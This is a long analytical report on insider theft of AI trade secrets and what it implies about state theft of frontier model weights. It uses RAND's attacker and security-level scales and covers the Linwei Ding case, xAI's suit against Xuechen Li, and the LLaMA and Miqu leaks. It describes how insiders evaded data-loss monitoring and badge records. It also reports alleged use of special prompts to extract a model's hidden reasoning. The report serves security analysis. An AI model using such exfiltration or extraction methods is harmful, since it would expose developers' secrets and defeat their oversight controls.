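# What insider document theft shows about nation-state theft of frontier model weights

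## Documents, weights and methods as targets

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models hold chip and network designs, training methods and finished models that rivals and foreign governments want. Most publicly known thefts so far involve employees who copied documents. Security researchers and some legislators fear a different kind of theft, in which a foreign intelligence service steals a leading model or the know-how to build one.

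One natural argument from the employee cases is that a state could take a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the best level of its day. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied internal files for about a year, and a state has far more people, money and skill than one engineer.

An engineer copying company documents differs in four ways from a state stealing a frontier model. The engineer is a single employee, while the state could have an organisation with perhaps hundreds of staff on the job. The engineer took documents, while the state would want the model or the methods behind it. An employee can copy files they already have access to, but an outside service must first break in or recruit somebody who works there. The defences may also differ, because a company can put controls around its models that it never puts around ordinary files. The state's greater capability strengthens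 the inference from the engineer's case to the state's, but the model may have much stronger protection than a design note, which would weaken it.

### What there is to steal

Design documents are written descriptions of chips, networks, software and data centres. One might specify, for example, how the network in a data centre links thousands of processors so that they can train one model together. A thief can read the specification on the first day, pass it to engineers, compare it with an existing design, and perhaps avoid a mistake that the original company had to discover for itself. But the specification cannot be run, and turning it into a working computer takes suppliers, factories and a long stretch of engineering. Somebody then still has to train a model on that computer.

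Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. OpenAI's servers, for instance, must load GPT-4's weights before GPT-4 can answer anyone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, singles out weights because they bring together everything that went into the model, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights must assemble all of those inputs again.

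According to RAND, anyone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to use it. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The second is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. A thief with suitable hardware could therefore have the model running almost at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, adds that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer.

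An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. RAND also published the fullest treatment of insights as something to steal, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It sorts insights by whether they help before and during training (such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data), after training, or when the model is running. It leaves out weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

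Their worked example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A thief who had obtained the core of that method before researchers published it would have had no model to run, but would have had a way to make any large language model much more usable, including every later model the thief trained. On the first day, then, someone holding a stolen insight can start an experiment if they have the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Without those, they can sell the insight or hand it to someone better equipped.

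A lone employee usually has no use for a training method except to take it to a new employer or a backer, but a state with its own AI industry can use the method itself.

The value of an insight is harder to determine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. This rate shows why methods as a class are valuable, but it also suggests that any single method may soon lose its advantage as other laboratories find it or something better. The RAND team accept that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. They do not quantify the damage from losing a particular insight.

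Documents, weights and insights overlap in practice. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal write-up and in a few researchers' memories, and weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. A folder of design documents may therefore contain an algorithmic insight. Whether a case of "document theft" included one depends on which files were taken.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, falls outside all of this, although it often appears in the same news stories. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI accused people it associates with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of using special prompts to extract normally hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI counted up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. It also said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems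 or got into a database. If the accusation is right, Moonshot may have copied some of the models' abilities, but it did not take the weights, so the episode is poor evidence about whether anyone could.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

The terms "a state" and "an insider" are too vague for reasoning about attackers. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged. Each class describes a single operation by its staff, duration, budget and starting position.

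| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
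| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC3 (insiders) | Far less money and expertise than the syndicates | No set figure | Authorised access to sensitive material | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
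| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in more than one of them. RAND assumes that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The claim that a state could steal a frontier model can therefore refer to either class, and an OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. The budgets also understate a state's resources because they cover only the specific operation. An agency that already maintains a stock of hacking tools pays far less to reuse them than a newcomer would pay to develop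 them.

The scale has limits. RAND built it as a common vocabulary, in consultation with experts, and did not derive the figures by counting attacks. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five attacker classes. Each level should stop the attacker class of the same number, and each includes everything in the levels below it. RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most of those states' top-priority operations.

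Brass-Gershovich and colleagues split the levels by asset, into WSL for weights and ISL for insights. Protecting an insight means reaching a suitable WSL for the underlying models and then adding further measures. But the two levels can differ. The RAND team describe a developer that might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it judged the weights to be the more likely target. This limits what can be inferred from Ding. When an employee leaves with documents, the theft exposes a weakness in how the company guarded those documents, but the theft alone doesn't show whether the weights were under the same regime or a much stricter one.

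### Why insiders share a class with criminal syndicates

An employee acting alone falls in OC3, and state services fall in OC4 and OC5. OC3 also covers a syndicate of ten professional hackers with a million dollars, which has little in common with one disgruntled engineer, and RAND acknowledges that OC3 is the most diverse of its classes. It groups them because robust protection against insiders takes about as much investment as robust protection against a syndicate, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark therefore combines both sets of measures. SL2, one level down, leaves insiders out of its threat model, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

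Controls that limit what an employee can copy also limit an outsider who has stolen that employee's credentials or taken over their laptop.

Because the levels are cumulative, a system that lets an insider steal an asset has probably fallen short of SL3 for that asset, and therefore of SL4 and SL5. The theft is thus some evidence that a state could steal the asset too. But the shortfall may be in a measure that matters mainly against insiders, such as monitoring staff for unusual copying. In that case, the theft is little evidence of how well the system would withstand an outside attack.

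The second consequence is that an insider's class depends on whether they work for a state. RAND's classes nest, so an OC4 operation has all the capacities of an OC3 one. RAND also lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company among its attack methods. An engineer who steals on their own account belongs in OC3, but one recruited and equipped by an intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. Classifying a case therefore depends on what the prosecution can prove about who directed the theft and who helped.

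### The public record on stolen weights

There is almost no public evidence about the theft of model weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Their finding does not cover leaks, and RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled.

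No public report up to early October 2026 appears to have changed that. The closest to an update is a Reuters story by Alexandra Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine translation into French that is still clear on the main point. It contrasts the many reported cases of distillation by Chinese companies with the few known cases of stolen weights. "Few" could mean more than none, but the story gives no example.

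Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. That a legislator in his position had to ask suggests the companies have disclosed little about failed attempts, let alone successful ones.

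The lack of publicly known weight thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Employee thefts, by contrast, become public through prosecutions, which put evidence before a court. A state service that copied a model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft.

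## The Google case: what Linwei Ding took and what was proved

Most of the basic facts in Linwei Ding's case have held up through two indictments, an 11-day trial and a series of rulings after the verdict. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, the federal crime of stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Any use of the case as evidence about states has to account for that ruling, which was based largely on the order of events.

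### A job search that became a start-up

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software running on it and the AI models they supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the March 2024 announcement of his first indictment.

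By August 2020 Ding was in touch with a recruiter in China. The Wire China reports that the recruiter introduced him to six companies from 2021 to early 2022, with little success. One wanted him to have more experience with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train their models. Another worried that Google built so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. Google's documents are also harder to use elsewhere, because the designs in them fit Google's own chips and software.

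In April 2022 the recruiter matched Ding with Yuan Ye, chairman of the data-security start-up Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, who wanted a chief technology officer. The two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files of Google material to a personal cloud account. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted without leaving Google. After more uploads in June and July, his account held nearly 600 documents. In August Yuan asked him to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal document library. Ding replied that it would be better to wait until he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential once they had left the job.

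While still a Google employee, Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. ChatGPT came out during that trip. He and Yuan began planning a supercomputer for training large language models, under the name Zhisuan ("smart computing"), and in April 2023 they pitched it to three large investment firms. None invested, and one, Sinovation Ventures, said it needed a more detailed explanation of the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible. A second run of uploads from Google ended that spring. Ding then left Rongshu and continued with Zhisuan as its chief executive.

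On 30 May 2023 Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator founded by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi. Prosecutors alleged that he cheated to get in. He named a Google vice-president who had never met him as a referee, and gave an email address for the referee that Ding himself controlled. He also submitted a demonstration video which, prosecutors said, showed him explaining technology Google had built. A MiraclePlus executive opened the video in August, according to computer logs.

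Ding's recorded dealings with Chinese state bodies date from that autumn. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and told Lu that it would co-invest 10 million yuan, and would add computing power and project support if Lu took part in the company. He visited a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. He also prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a government scheme that pays researchers to bring their expertise to China. In the application, he promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure, according to *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2025 announcement of the second indictment.

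On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He claimed in his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. He listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among the prospective customers. A Zhisuan document from the same month described Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

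### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Ding copied text and images from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* and the Justice Department's announcements both describe these steps. Google ran data-loss prevention software, which is meant to detect the copying or uploading of confidential files, and the Justice Department alleged that Ding's method evaded it.

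The software was one of several controls. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* lists the others described in the indictment. Google authenticated every device on its network, required a second proof of identity for work accounts, restricted sensitive material to a subset of employees and logged staff activity, including transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Authentication could not stop Ding, because he was logging in as himself on his own laptop. The logs could have exposed him, but they set off no alarm during about a year of uploads.

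Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on the 2nd. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about Google's employees, which made the security team suspect that he meant to change jobs and poach colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, and that he had kept the files as evidence of his work. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential documents, and Fuller closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

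Ding took that call in China, but Google's entry records showed him in California. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports, citing the indictment, that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building there on 4, 6 and 8 December. Prosecutors later identified the colleague as a former intern of Ding's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

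Ding resigned on 26 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to a personal computer less than two weeks earlier. If both dates are right, he downloaded the files after swearing in the affidavit that he had deleted them.

On 29 December, Google's security staff received a tip about the Beijing presentation. They locked Ding's laptop remotely and searched its activity logs, where they found the hundreds of earlier uploads. Surveillance footage then exposed the badge scans. Google told the FBI within days. On 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was booked to fly to Beijing, agents searched his home and found the files in his cloud account.

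The discovery came about 19 months after the first upload and began when someone told Google about a public event. The logs were good evidence once somebody had a reason to read them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the exfiltration. That is fair for the 66 files in December 2023, but the discovery of the main theft depended on the tip. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves behave similarly but less blatantly, and he pointed to Ding's "marketing spree". A quieter thief would not have drawn that tip, so the cases that reach court may over-represent careless thieves, and a control that caught Ding late might have missed a careful one entirely.

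### Counting the files

News reports give very different figures for what Ding took. Most of them are compatible, because they count different things at different stages.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 unique files | Confidential files uploaded, May 2022 to May 2023 | U.S. Department of Justice, first indictment |
| More than 1,000 unique files | The same uploads, recounted | U.S. Department of Justice, second indictment |
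| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All the uploads, as prosecutors counted them at trial | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents | The uploads that prosecutors said held trade secrets | Bloomberg Government |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said held trade secrets | The Wire China |
| "More than two thousand pages" | Apparently the same pages, rounded | U.S. Department of Justice, verdict |

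The two indictments give minimum figures, so the trial total doesn't contradict them. The last three rows cover only the documents that prosecutors counted as containing trade secrets, about 8% of all the documents and 17% of the pages. Ding had uploaded 55 of these 105 documents by the end of July 2022, which leaves about 50 for the second run in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged a transfer of 14,000 files, but "files" is almost certainly a slip for "pages". The 66 files of December 2023 fall outside the period these totals cover.

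The trade secrets described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. They included the architecture of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, its own AI chips) and of its GPU systems. They also covered the software the chips use to communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one machine, and the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed to move data quickly between computers. According to *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

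These are design documents. Some could also contain algorithmic insights, since better orchestration software makes a model cheaper to train, but no public account identifies a training method among them. No public account lists model weights among the material Ding took, either. His job gave him access to information about Google's models, but that does not imply access to the weights, and no report describes him trying to reach them.

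A central dispute at trial was how well Google had guarded even the documents. A trade secret must be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. The defence attacked all three elements. It argued that Google had published much of the technology in patents, and that an isolated document was worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the machines. Ding's lawyers also pointed to inconsistent labelling, including a cartoon marked confidential, and claimed that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files.

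The jury rejected the defence after deliberating for about three hours. The verdict doesn't settle whether 160,000 people had access to "many" of the documents, as defence lawyers claimed. The law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy, and a company can meet that test while letting a very large workforce read a document. The indictment describes narrower access. If the defence's figure is even roughly right, Ding needed little more than an ordinary staff account to reach much of what he took.

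### What economic espionage requires

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. A second indictment charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Trade secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and each count carried up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its "instrumentalities" (bodies it controls), and each count carried up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

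Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to any government. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in April 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he held that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. A person can therefore commit economic espionage without meeting a foreign official, if they intend the theft to benefit a foreign government.

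Even so, Chhabria had doubts about the evidence from the beginning. He let the charges proceed because a Zhisuan memo described marketing the company to public universities and municipal governments. But he called it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state rather than take advantage of an opportunity it was offering. Law360's *USA v. Ding* notes that at a hearing earlier that month he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved another country. In 2022 the Biden administration had ended the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions whose cases against academics of Chinese origin had mostly failed, but promised to pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The number of espionage charges therefore depends partly on what prosecutors are looking for.

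### Guilty on fourteen counts, then on seven

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips. An FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", but the statute did not require prosecutors to prove that.

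Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected their argument that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He put off deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

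That question depended on timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of their evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, when he was looking for partners and customers. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in the spring from what he did in the autumn.

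The prosecution had two replies. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies and later carried out the plan. The events of that autumn would then be evidence of an intention he already had. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman relied on the download of December 2023, by which time Ding had certainly been courting the state. She called the uploads and the download "different means of committing the same crime", part of one continuing course of conduct.

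Chhabria accepted neither. In his view, Ding had completed the crime by April 2023, and prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. Apart from timing, he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by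 late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

The court found no government ties in the trial evidence as a whole. This is more informative about Ding's relationship with the state than a ruling based only on timing would have been, since a better-argued prosecution might have won on the December download. The finding is still limited to what prosecutors could present, and a court can't rule out a contact that nobody discovered. But prosecutors had Ding's messages with Yuan and with his own staff, and apparently found no intelligence officer or other official directing him in them.

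Two practising lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the case also shows how a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, at sentencing, the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions have some basis, since Ding copied patiently for a year but his business plans kept changing and his security was poor.

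### The sentence, the sanctions and two appeals

NDTV Profit reports that on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for the offence. In its sentencing memorandum, quoted by Mint, the defence described Zhisuan as "defunct" and warned that Ding might have to leave the United States.

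On 19 October the US State Department then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions may freeze their US assets and restrict their banking, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. They appear to rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from early 2023 that lets the government punish foreign companies for trade secret theft. Officials had first used it only that February, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

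The State Department said that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and said that the sanctions came without prior communication. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which alleges that MiraclePlus acquired 7% of Zhisuan, and with The Wire China's report that Ding signed an investment agreement on 20 November 2023. Google found Ding out within six weeks of that date, so the money could have never arrived, but no public report settles whether it did.

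China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press report *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (Business Standard, 2026). The State Department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. A company can meet that description because its founder stole files, so the sanctions are not evidence that engineers in China used those files. No judge or jury had to approve the sanctions before they took effect.

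In late October 2026, the Justice Department was still appealing the acquittal. Ding was also still appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Where the case sits on RAND's scale

Ding belongs in OC3, among the insiders with authorised access. The courts have not found that a state recruited, paid or equipped him, and his conduct did not resemble a well-supported operation. Prosecutors said he posed as his own referee by email, and he got a former intern to scan his badge.

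A successful government appeal would restore the jury's finding that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but it would not show that the theft was a state operation. Economic espionage doesn't require the government to have sponsored the theft or even known about it. Even on the strongest reading of the original verdict on all 14 counts, Ding stole for his own company in the hope of selling to the state.

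Ding copied the files using only the access his job gave him. By RAND's reasoning, the theft suggests that in 2022 and 2023 Google protected these documents at a level below SL3, the security level meant to stop insiders. Google's monitoring missed the main uploads, its badge records showed him in the United States while he was in China, and its investigator accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the company's files. This evidence does not show how Google protected the weights of its Gemini models.

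No one has shown that the files were useful to anyone in China. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", but that was a claim about their potential use. According to The Wire China, the prosecution offered no evidence that he forwarded the trade secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. Fondo, Ding's lawyer, argued in closing that Ding had not used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The closest thing to a transfer is the demonstration video that the MiraclePlus executive opened, if prosecutors were right about what it showed.

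Someone else could still have seen the files. Ding spent nearly five months in China while the first batch was in his personal account, and he could have passed on much from memory without leaving a trace. But Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides its founder, and none of the reports describes it building the supercomputer it advertised.

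## Other public losses of AI secrets and weights

Ding was an employee who copied design documents and later hoped to do business with Chinese state bodies. A handful of other public cases each differ from his in one respect, such as where the thief went, what they took or how they gained access. No one has proved that a state played a role in any of these other cases.

### An engineer leaving for a rival

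Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped develop and train its Grok models. The company sued him in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), on 25 July Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. By 1 August he had accepted a job at OpenAI, and that day he signed a certificate stating he had returned all of xAI's material.

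xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. The software had evidently recorded the upload without stopping it. Even so, xAI took 17 days to find the copying, while Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. That was fast enough to catch Li before his first day at OpenAI, which was to be 19 August. It would have been far too slow if he had meant to pass the files to a foreign service on the day he copied them.

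xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and then failed to supply the password to the account that held the files. He had changed it after receiving the company's demand letter, and his lawyer said he did not remember the new one.

Most of this is one side's account, and the main ruling against Li was provisional. On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order, which judges grant on early evidence to prevent harm while a case continues. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. Li's lawyer had already conceded that Lin would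 issue the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

The FBI was also investigating Li. Agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a running account by the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler. No criminal charge against him appears to have become public since.

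The material Li allegedly took is closer than Ding's to what a rival laboratory would want. xAI first described it only as "cutting-edge AI technologies", but later alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code. xAI says its secrets in that code and architecture included the processes for training and fine-tuning the model. If so, Li took a large amount of algorithmic insight. The company lists model weights among its trade secrets in general, but its specific allegations concern code. It notes that Li is a Chinese national and warns that "foreign entities" could use the data, but does not allege that any government was involved.

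xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, claiming that its rival had encouraged Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to take the code. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She dismissed the revised suit on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

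The February ruling doesn't settle what Li or Fraiture did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. This applies to Lin's statement, quoted in the Daily Journal, that the two men "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices".

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer before he started work there. Even if he had started, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI used its code. Beck Reed Riden explain that courts usually infer use from signs visible outside the company. In a 2019 dispute over self-driving cars, a court relied partly on an expert's opinion that a rival could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks since an employee had left. AI developers release models with new abilities so often that a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence. Similarly, if a foreign laboratory used a stolen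 training method, its next model might look like the product of ordinary progress.

### Google files and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google hardware engineer, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports 14 counts of conspiracy, trade secret theft and destroying evidence. Soroor had interned at Google, and Khosravi had applied there several times without getting a job. All three are Iranian nationals.

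Prosecutors allege that the group took confidential documents from Google and other technology companies and moved them to personal devices, to work devices linked to one another's employers, and to Iran, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Google secrets concerned the Tensor processor in Pixel phones, including processor security and cryptography. That chip is different from the Tensor Processing Units in Ding's case, which Google uses to train and run AI models, so these documents are further from frontier AI than Ding's were.

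L'Orient Today reports that, according to the Justice Department, Samaneh Ghandali and Khosravi travelled to Iran in December 2023, and a personal device associated with her was used to open the documents during the trip. If so, Google's secrets were on a device within reach of the Iranian state. This would not show that anyone in the government asked for them or saw them, though headlines saying the secrets went "to Iran" can give that impression.

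The charges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) do not include economic espionage. The indictment came only weeks after a jury convicted Ding of that charge and six months before he was acquitted of it, so the acquittal doesn't explain the omission. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence that the defendants meant to benefit a foreign government, or may have preferred charges that were simpler to prove.

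Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. By then Ding had finished about a year of uploads that Google had not noticed. Google's monitoring could therefore catch an employee, but not reliably. If prosecutors are right about December, revoking Ghandali's access also did not affect copies that had already left the company.

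The allegations remain unproved. Reports from the week of the arrests record first court appearances and no pleas.

### Weights that left through authorised copies

The two best-known losses of model weights began with copies that the developer had chosen to share. Both cases are dated, because the models were small and widely distributed compared with today's closely guarded frontier models.

In early 2023 Meta was giving the weights of LLaMA, its large language model, to researchers, government officials and members of civil society whose applications it approved. That March the weights appeared on the internet forum 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion weights as a torrent. People who download a torrent can also pass pieces of it to others, so deleting the original copy doesn't stop it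 spreading. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak, and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

The second leak came from a customer. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan, and users suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and, according to VentureBeat, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify its model.

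Mensch called Miqu an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the model did have modest origins, since Mistral had built it from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. The Decoder reports that on most tests, early testers still found the compressed copy as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, so it was useful to whoever downloaded it.

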